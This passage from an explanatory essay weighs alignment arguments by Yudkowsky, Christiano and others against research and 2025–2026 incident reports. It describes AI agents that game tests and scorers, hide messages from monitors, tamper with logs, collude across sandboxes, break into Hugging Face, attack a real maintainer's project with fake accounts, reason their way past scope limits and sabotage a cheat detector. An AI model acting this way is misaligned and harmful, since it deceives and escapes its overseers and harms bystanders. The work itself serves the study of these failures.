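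The researchers tested the method on five small computational problems. In one, the agent was shown a way of shuffling 64 items and had to say where an item would be after repeating the shuffle several times. To find its position after ten shuffles, the researchers asked where it would be after five, and then where an item in that position would be after five more. The agent learned all five problems almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

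However, a short program took the human's place, and the researchers already knew how to split every problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that these experiments did not test whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

Amplification also does not keep the trained agent narrow. The steps exist only during training, and X may learn to solve the whole problem in an unrelated way. Christiano and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient. If the method worked on molecular engineering, X might therefore be the general reasoner that the fifth premise predicts. The hope is that its aims would be better than those of a reasoner trained on results, because it would have learned from a team with a person in charge. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with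 an added safeguard, in which the human and the current model together inspect the new model as it changes.

### Supervising the process

Ought (2022), a non-profit research organisation, generalised Christiano's idea into an argument for supervising how a system works instead of what it achieves. Its example was an AI that advises a business. Developers could train the AI on trades, product launches and hiring decisions, and reward whatever turned out to be profitable. Alternatively, they could train it to imitate decisions that a supervisor judges to be good before the results are known, after examining them thoroughly with AI tools.

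Ought placed Drexler's scheme between these two, because his services have clear roles but each learns from its results. A protein generator trained on results might find excellent proteins in a way that no chemist understands. Under Ought's approach, someone would have to understand why each step towards the protein made sense. This makes it harder for the generator to exploit a flaw in the score. The approach also works for tasks such as long-range forecasting, whose results arrive too late to train on.

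Supervising every step takes a lot of expert time. One reader of Ought's argument thought that people might do better to use their limited time to specify the desired outcome more carefully. In a thousand hours, experts could check 60,000 steps at a minute each, or write a much better test of the finished product. The test is probably the better use of time for a translator or a chess program, but it is less useful for a machine that people consider too dangerous to run.

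Ought had earlier studied "factored cognition", its name for thinking that many people do in small, separate pieces. In one format, programmers worked on a puzzle in a relay, each spending about ten minutes before leaving notes for the next, who had never seen the puzzle. In another, participants judged arguments about film reviews without reading everything the arguments relied on. Unlike the 2018 experiments on amplification, these exploratory experiments involved real people dividing real problems, but they were too small to determine whether research can be done in such pieces.

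### Doubts about the pieces and the whole

Yudkowsky wrote a long criticism of Christiano's approach in March 2018, which MIRI later published with Christiano's replies. His overall complaint was that the proposal had "a lot of free variables". Christiano could answer each objection by adjusting one part of the proposal, but Yudkowsky suspected that the adjustment caused problems in another, and he could not find one set of choices that made everything work.

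One of Yudkowsky's objections was that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but training a network produces only an inexact copy. That copy would have to keep the person's intelligence and good character even when developers assembled thousands of copies into an enormous bureaucracy, a situation no human has ever been in. He called this "a pretty huge ask". Christiano later replied that progress in language modelling had made Yudkowsky's view look much worse than it did in 2018. Christiano has a point about competence, since language models now imitate thoughtful people well enough to be useful in many unfamiliar settings. It is harder to tell from a model's text whether it also has a person's motives.

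Yudkowsky also distinguished getting a property X from getting "X and only X". A team can check that a proposed protein binds its target, and it can train an agent to produce proteins that pass this check. Checking that nothing else influenced the agent's choice is much harder. If a subtly bad purpose also guided the agent, every answer could still pass its test. Small steps help insofar as they leave less room for a hidden purpose, but a purpose spread over a thousand steps might not be visible in any of them.

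Christiano answered Yudkowsky's general pessimism by pointing out that amplification aims to start with a weak aligned system and keep it aligned through each round, rather than align a very powerful system all at once. The overseers would then always be nearly as capable as the system they are training. Buck Shlegeris, who had worked with Christiano on the 2018 experiments, guessed how Yudkowsky would respond. An aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would help people build one with an IQ of 200, but even the first, dumb system would have to come from a learning method powerful enough to produce dangerous aims inside it, so the process could fail at the first step. The disagreement is then about what weak trained systems are like inside, which nobody could examine very well in 2018.

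John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that the pieces would produce the capability. He agreed that people sometimes divide work very successfully, as on a production line or in a market with many interchangeable suppliers. But he argued that they have no general way to divide problems, and a plan that relies on division has to divide every subproblem as well. Suppose a project has 200 subproblems and people have a 99 per cent chance of finding a good way to split each. If these chances are independent, they have only about a 13 per cent chance of splitting all 200 well.

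A group could give an awkward subproblem to one member to work on for a month. Wentworth granted that this lets a group match any individual, but that member is no longer taking small steps. In an AI system, one model would then do a large piece of unsupervised thinking, and if inventing nanotechnology requires even a few such pieces, they may well be the ones Yudkowsky called deep.

Christiano and colleagues, like Drexler, had cited human organisations to support their proposal. They thought copies of an AI would be easier to coordinate than employees because they would have no office politics or conflicting interests. Wentworth replied that the copies in most such proposals imitate people, so they would be as bad as people at dividing problems. This is a reasonable worry about imitation, but it doesn't apply to a model that learns from practice how to divide problems and becomes better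 at it than any manager.

### A million moves without a mistake

Errors also accumulate over long chains of small steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed how to overcome this problem for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Language models that tried to write out the whole solution had failed beyond about six disks.

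Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call received the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each request until one answer led every other by *k* votes.

To calculate the chance of success, let *p* be the probability that a single vote is right, and assume that all the wrong votes go to the same rival. When the right answer wins, it has received exactly *k* more votes than the rival. Exchanging right and wrong votes turns each such sequence into one in which the rival wins, and makes it ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability

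1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of getting *s* steps right in a row, if their errors are independent, is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, the formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle.

| Required lead *k* | Chance of an error at one step | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
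| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96,059,602 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes only about one extra call per step and makes success nearly certain where failure had been probable. This works only because the steps are small enough for the system to compare answers. If each call had to produce a thousand moves, two calls would hardly ever agree on a completely correct sequence, and by the same model the expected cost would rise more than ten-thousandfold.

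In the actual run, GPT-4.1 mini made an error about once in a thousand short answers, and a three-vote lead was enough to complete the puzzle without a mistake. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens because they were more often wrong. The model made an error twice in a row at more steps than chance would predict, and discarding these answers also reduced the number of such steps. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. In some wrong answers, the model mistook the disk at the bottom of a peg for the one at the top.

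The assumption of independent errors matters when a step's answer is chosen by vote. If a model is right only 40 per cent of the time at some step and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, requiring the winning answer to lead by four votes leaves a 16 per cent chance of choosing the right one. Requiring a larger lead lowers that chance.

### Who finds the steps

The prompt for each move included a rule that solves the puzzle. The model had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, unless the previous move had been of that disk, in which case it had to make the only legal move of another disk. A few lines of ordinary code can follow this rule perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated "execution", carrying out a known plan, from the "insights" needed to find one.

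In a small experiment, models also chose how to divide the work. Some calls of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95 per cent of the six-digit ones, much better than a single call. Choosing how to split a problem goes beyond following instructions, but schoolchildren learn to do this for long multiplication, and the method appears many times in any language model's training data.

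An inventor of nanotechnology would have to find steps that nobody has written down, and voting is a poor way to find them. Meyerson and colleagues' method requires the right answer to be reasonably likely and more common than any wrong one. New ideas usually don't meet this condition. Suppose engineers ask a model a thousand times why a molecular clamp keeps failing. It gives the same conventional but mistaken explanation 300 times, and the correct explanation, which requires dropping an old assumption, once. A vote will return the conventional explanation almost every time, however large a winning margin the engineers require.

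Small steps could still help if the system collected rare ideas instead of voting them out. Separate judges could assess each of the thousand explanations. If they recognise the good one 90 per cent of the time and wrongly accept 1 per cent of the rest, about eleven explanations will reach the laboratory, which is few enough to test, and the right one will probably be among them. The approach therefore depends less on whether modest models can think of a deep idea than on whether they can recognise one, and on whether recognition also divides into small steps. People often reject good new ideas at first, so a 90 per cent success rate may be optimistic.

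Meyerson and colleagues suggested that very small steps could make AI safer, because each call sees only what it needs and has little chance to conspire with others. This was true of their puzzle, where each call knew only about disks, but somebody had to understand the whole puzzle to write the rule. For a nanosystem, the person or model that chooses the steps would need the same broad view as the overseer in Drexler's scheme.

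### Rewarding one step at a time

Even when people do understand the individual steps, a system trained by reinforcement may learn to arrange them into a strategy nobody intended. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to prevent this. They worked at Google DeepMind, and the senior author was Rohin Shah, who had discussed alignment with Yudkowsky in 2021. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action *aₜ* at time *t* that leads to the largest total

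rₜ + E[rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …]

where each *r* is a reward. Under MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, the action has to maximise

rₜ + A(sₜ, aₜ)

where *A* is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, given the state *sₜ*. The system can still take actions that pay off far in the future, but only if the overseer can see the point of them in advance.

In one of the three tests of MONA, an agent on a small grid had to push a single box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each move. If the intended solution takes 6 moves, it scores 0.94. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can put both boxes in the hole, and if this takes 20 moves, it scores 1.80. An agent trained in the ordinary way learns to do this. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera brings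 no immediate reward and no approval from the overseer, so the agent doesn't learn it. In the published data for a version with a neural network, which Heath (2026) reanalysed in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and the MONA agent never did.

The other experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps each. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so trivial that almost any program would pass. It scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests but lower on a better set that it had not seen.

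In the remaining test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A second model checked for mentions of nationality and found almost none, yet the ordinary model did better than it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality. Unlike the MONA model, it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 favourably, but described the same figures as a cause for concern when the applicant was English.

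Both models had received the same feedback on their summaries, so the result is strong evidence that supervising each step isn't enough if the system is also rewarded for what the steps achieve together. A similar problem could arise in a design process where one model writes specifications and later gets feedback on whether the finished product worked. The specifications could come to carry messages that no reviewer notices.

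MONA can keep a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues illustrated this with AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it, so a system trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. Allowing such moves does no harm in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. In a task with an imperfect score, an incomprehensible strategy may be either a discovery or a way of cheating, and using MONA means giving up the discoveries to avoid the cheating. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because these could still do only limited harm.

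The overseer could be more capable than one person. Farquhar and colleagues suggested research teams, prediction markets and other AIs as sources of approval, and a team built by amplification could be another. But approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the loan model finish the task and used its result as approval, the hidden messages came back. Heath tried training a model to supply the approval in the camera test. His best agent didn't cheat, but it completed the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with ideal approval. His runs were very short, so the agent had probably not finished learning.

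MONA also doesn't prevent harm within a single step. The overseers must make each step small enough for them to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. A 5-megabyte assembly file written in a single step would meet neither condition. The agent still has an incentive to make its next action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA removes only the incentive that training gives a model to pursue long-term aims, so a model that already had such aims could continue to pursue them.

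### Whether rewards for results have won

In 2022 Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he expected the first transformative systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback, then carry out impressive projects by combining those abilities in large collaborations, which would involve many people at first and fewer over time. Yudkowsky had dismissed the idea of training an AI on millions of safe tasks and then having it build nanotechnology. Christiano thought this dismissal didn't address the kind of system people were likely to build. He also expected that by the time an AI could invent decisive nanotechnology, slightly weaker AIs would already have transformed research.

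One reply is that a single system may never have to produce a whole advanced design in one step, whether or not it could. Molecular engineering offers many intermediate products, such as binders, clamps and motors, and people could check each one before going on. The reply is less convincing if some necessary idea has no useful intermediate stage, or if a competitor goes straight to the final design while others work in stages.

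However, developers have not generally supervised the reasoning within each task, despite encouraging early evidence. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a paper from OpenAI, reported that a model trained on people's judgements of each line of a mathematical solution picked out correct solutions 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for one trained only on final answers. But the reasoning models that followed relied heavily on rewards for results. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely by rewarding correct final answers. Its researchers had also tried scoring individual steps, but found that the steps were hard to define, judging them was unreliable and the model learned to exploit the judge.

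In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, rewarding results has so far worked better than supervising steps. Nobody has published a comparison in which a leading laboratory spent equal effort on both methods at full scale, so it isn't clear how much worse a determined attempt at supervising steps would perform. Christiano was right that training would use many small tasks with quick feedback, but the tasks have grown longer, and within each one the model can use any method it finds to reach the reward.

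Rewarding results works only if there are results to reward. A laboratory that designs nanosystems can't run millions of them during training, so step-by-step supervision has an opening there that it doesn't have in mathematics. The laboratory might still prefer to reward high scores in a simulator, which can evaluate designs continuously without needing them explained. Training would then push the model to find the simulator's mistakes, and noticing this would depend mainly on the people reading the model's steps.

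## How current AI agents behave on hard technical tasks

A simulator's mistakes do harm only if a model finds and exploits them, and recent experience suggests that models will. Developers now run language models as agents. A program carries out each action the model writes, returns the result and lets the model continue, sometimes for days. Some agents given hard technical tasks have cheated on tests, broken into computers that were not part of the task and tried to deceive strangers, though nobody asked them to.

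Yudkowsky's argument suggests that such conduct comes with competence, because a system that is good at finding ways to get a result will also find ways that exploit the test, the network and the people nearby. But developers also rewarded these models for passing tests, and testers often put them in unusual situations. If competence alone were responsible, more capable models would misbehave more regardless of who trained them, whereas misbehavior caused by rewards and test conditions would vary between developers and with the instructions.

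### Passing the test without doing the task

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of agent program. In some cases it obtained information about hidden tests, or source code that gave away the answer.

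Sol's time horizon is about 11 hours if attempts in which it cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The interval is so wide partly because excluding the attempts left no data for several of the longest informative tasks, which suggests that Sol cheated most on the tasks that were hardest to do honestly.

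Rewarding results could produce this pattern. Let *p* be the chance that honest work passes a test, *q* the chance that a shortcut passes it, and *d* the chance that developers notice the shortcut and withhold the reward. On average, the shortcut earns more when

q(1 − d) > p

Suppose a shortcut works 60 per cent of the time and developers catch half of the successful ones, so it earns the reward 30 per cent of the time. Training would then favour honest work on an easy task where honest work passes 90 per cent of the time, but favour the shortcut by six to one on a hard task where honest work passes 5 per cent of the time. A model could therefore behave well on nearly everything its developers check and still cheat on tasks at the limit of its ability, and designing a nanosystem would be one of those tasks. A weak model would rarely find a shortcut that works, but the preference for shortcuts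 would come from the reward, not from competence.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, looked for cheating in its own evaluations of hacking skill. In these evaluations, a model must break into a simulated system while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to exceed the limits, unprompted. The Decoder gives the rates for OpenAI's models as 14.1 per cent of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Anthropic's as 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points. If the other models had about as many runs, the differences among OpenAI's three could easily be chance.

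AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and concluded that the details of training substantially affect the rate. This counts against the idea that competence alone causes cheating. But even if more capable models cheat no more often, their cheats may do more damage and be harder to detect.

One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A person might have reported that the task seemed broken. The incident fits Yudkowsky's picture of a search that continues beyond the bounds of the problem, though it also required a faulty test.

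When asked about their conduct, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Any plan to make a design system safe by questioning it about its designs would have to address this.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because a company that notices crude cheating would probably also notice a systematic attempt to gain power. But OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR therefore warned that if future models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to evade detection. Under its agreement with METR, OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, but METR reports that the review did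 not change its conclusions.

### Twelve hundred agents and a scorer

A much larger incident followed in July. While OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

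From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) used an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days researching together how to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, the attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

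The agents had to score well, and they cheated to do it. Getting the scorer to accept their cheats required understanding the scorer, so they attacked a company that might hold information about it. Each step served the one before, but the last had nothing to do with the original exercise. This is the closest behaviour so far to what instrumental convergence predicts, and it arose from the modest goal of passing a test.

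However, the exercise was about breaking into computers. An agent that had been practising this all week did not have to generalise very far to break into Hugging Face, while an agent that designs proteins would have to generalise much further. Agents that could take part also did not always do so, and at least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

The incident is also relevant to Drexler's claim that collusion is easy to prevent. These agents came from one company, worked on one kind of task and exchanged messages for days, which are the conditions he had warned about. But they found a way to communicate despite sandboxes meant to keep them apart, so preventing collusion takes more than putting each system in its own sandbox.

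### Attacks on bystanders

Later in July, AISI discovered that models in its tests had acted against people unconnected to the tests. AISI was comparing two simulated networks where an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

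In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that the real target might later install (a supply-chain attack). It submitted the code to a genuine public project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed and caused no real-world harm.

The test conditions explain part of this. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and given the agents live internet access to download tools. The instructions specified which networks were in scope and named some systems that were not. But as OpenAI pointed out, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet, and AISI also listed this as a possible cause.

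Four earlier incidents involving Claude models have an even simpler possible explanation. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models were connected to it by mistake. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of an internet connection, and found no others as serious. The worst conduct is therefore rare even in tests that invite hacking.

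But confusion about what was real doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation at AISI without any connection to the outside world. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, because a model can read only so much text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and harmful. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts. An explicit section in the summary telling it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

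Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons did not support the claim. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found pointed towards the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. The researchers called this "motivated reasoning" and thought the motive was probably to finish the assigned task.

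This is uncomfortable evidence that means-seeking comes with competence. In Yudkowsky's terms, something in the system was selecting beliefs by where they led rather than by the evidence. But Mythos 5 produced more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, and later models behaved much better, so the flaw may come from a particular round of training. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

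### Rates in simulation

AISI has since measured how often models do this in fully simulated hacking challenges. In September 2026 it published results for GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with the hacking safeguards off. Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

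Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the earlier models ever did, so it had learned that permission mattered. But when an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 such scenarios. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the challenge. They counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider, whether or not the model completed the attack, so their figures for Astra and Sol differ slightly from those published in September.

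| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
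| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so a more capable model with the same disposition would probably go further. OpenAI's next two models did go further, as did Mythos 5 compared with Opus 4.8. Taken alone, these increases look like means-seeking that grows with competence.

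Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 show the opposite trend, which suggests that training can remove the behaviour. However, these models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to consider that somebody might be testing their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the later models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test.

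A model's recognition that it is being tested can also inflate the measured rate of harmful behaviour. Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have correctly believed that it was not attacking a real person. If so, the 32 per cent rate overstates how often it would attack real people. However, Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated, and that target was a real person.

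OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is consistent with AISI's results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model misbehaves in 0.5 per cent of ordinary tasks and 30 per cent of tasks where it gets stuck, while the old model's rates are 1 and 6 per cent. If models get stuck on one task in a thousand, the new model misbehaves about half as often overall but five times as often when stuck. An agent searching for a decisive design would be stuck most of the time, so AISI's test conditions resemble its situation more closely than OpenAI's do.

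### Hard work done as asked

Other large technical jobs have gone as their owners intended. In July 2026, a general language model ported Bun, a 535,496-line program that runs JavaScript code. Porting means rewriting software so that it works in a new language or setting. The model had to keep an enormous number of parts working together, and it produced the port people had asked for.

The Bun port counts against any simple claim that competence at long engineering tasks brings harmful side-projects with it. But honest work had a good chance of success there, because the old program already specified what the new one should do and people could run both and compare them. *p* was therefore high, and a shortcut would have gained little. A laboratory trying to build the first nanosystem would not have an earlier one to compare it with.

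Porting was a narrow and valuable job, but nobody trained a specialist model for it. A general model did the work, which supports Yudkowsky's forecast about which systems people will use for engineering but doesn't show that the port needed the model's other knowledge.

In December 2026, AISI reported a harder test, in which the models had to find the method themselves. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way through them, then asked agents to gain control of one part of it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

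AISI wrote that the agents "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. This is close to active science, which Yudkowsky ranked as the most dangerous kind of intellectual work, and general-purpose models did it without anyone telling them how. But experiments on a computer network produce results faster than experiments on molecules usually do. A configuration mistake had also given the agents a better starting position than AISI intended, and no human defenders were watching.

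AISI wanted resourcefulness here, since it set an objective and left the means open. The ability that solved this task is hard to distinguish from the one that led other agents to Hugging Face or to a stranger's software project. The cases differed in whether the agents' methods stayed within the limits set for them, and training a model to find methods that work does not by itself teach it what those limits are.

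### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Bad habits learned in one kind of task can spread to others. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained OpenAI's general model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. Afterwards, the model gave malicious or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, including some claiming that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

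Betley and colleagues then changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The flawed code was the same, but the broad change in the model's behavior disappeared. The model had therefore learned from what the examples implied about the assistant, as well as from the code.

A small calculation with invented figures shows how this could work. Suppose that 1 per cent of the assistant-like writers a model can imitate are malicious, and that a malicious one is 50 times as likely to slip a flaw into someone's code without a word. Seeing this happen raises the probability of malice to

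(0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99) ≈ 34%

If the user has asked for the flaw, malicious and helpful writers are about equally likely to supply it, so the probability that the writer is malicious stays at 1 per cent. Training that makes the flawed code more probable may also make everything else a writer of such code would produce more probable. Gradient descent could find this general change more easily than a special rule for code.

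In that experiment, people deliberately chose bad examples. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a more realistic process. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also became more likely to deceive, to cooperate with malicious people and to sabotage safety work. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool in 12 per cent of cases.

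Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on agent tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues later saw something similar in Mythos 5, which gave good answers to questions about an attack and carried out the attack anyway. One of the most effective remedies was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as readily, but most of the wider misconduct did not develop.

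For the argument about design, these results are evidence that the effects of training extend beyond the task as people define it, though they concern disposition, while Yudkowsky's example of red and blue cars concerned ability. They also raise a problem for the claim that competence is the source of danger, because in both studies researchers kept the technical behaviour and largely removed the broader harm by changing what the behaviour meant. If that method holds up for much stronger systems, developers could use it to train resourceful agents without making them malicious, but it would not stop an agent from taking a harmful route simply because the route works.

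### Plans inside the network

All of this evidence concerns outward behaviour. Ngo wasn't sure whether the poet in his example, who looks only a few words ahead, was doing search, and research on what happens inside networks is relevant to that example.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied almost the same case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completed rhyming couplets, using methods that identify patterns of internal activity corresponding to particular words or ideas. When the first line ended in "grab it", patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had written any of the second line. The model then wrote a line that led naturally to "rabbit".

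The researchers also changed these patterns. When they suppressed the one for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". The pattern for the final word therefore helped cause the words before it, as one would expect if the model was choosing those words to lead to that ending.

By the definition in terms of S(R(x)), this is a small piece of consequentialist reasoning. It arose in a network that had learned mainly by predicting the next word, which many people would have thought too short-sighted to produce a plan. Human poets choose their words with the rhyme in mind, so a model that works out the rhyme early can predict those words better. Yudkowsky can cite this as a case where training produced planning because planning was useful. Ngo can reply that the plan matches his description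 of the poet, since it covers one line and a couple of candidates, and its target is a word on the page. Lindsey and colleagues also found such patterns in only about half the poems they examined.

Researchers have found longer plans in game-playing networks. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without its usual tree search. In a selected set of puzzles, the researchers could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examined an agent that had learned to push boxes around a maze. It was not programmed to plan, but it formed internal representations of where it would push each box, and altering these changed its moves.

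So ordinary training can produce search inside a network even when developers haven't built it in. The chess network looks ahead only in chess and the maze agent only in mazes, so both are narrow, like AlphaGo. Language models have a far wider domain, but researchers have traced only short plans inside them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their project for days largely through written reasoning and messages, which people could read afterwards. This helps people oversee such agents as long as the important steps are still written down, but AISI has already found that models often cheat without writing any reasoning about it.

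## Which observations would tell the positions apart

Ngo and Yudkowsky can each cite the network that planned its rhymes as support, so it doesn't settle their disagreement. In 2021 they could not agree on what kind of evidence would settle it. Ngo wanted Yudkowsky's theory to have predicted something surprising in advance, and Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard for judging it.

### Neptune and probability theory

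In their third session, Ngo asked what successful predictions expected utility theory had made. Yudkowsky offered facts that everybody already accepts, for example that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they look for another. He thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence than anything in economics, because evolution had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savannah and they had also gone to the Moon. Ngo answered that any theory can be made to fit known facts, and that very clever people have badly overestimated how well an elegant theory fitted the data they already had.

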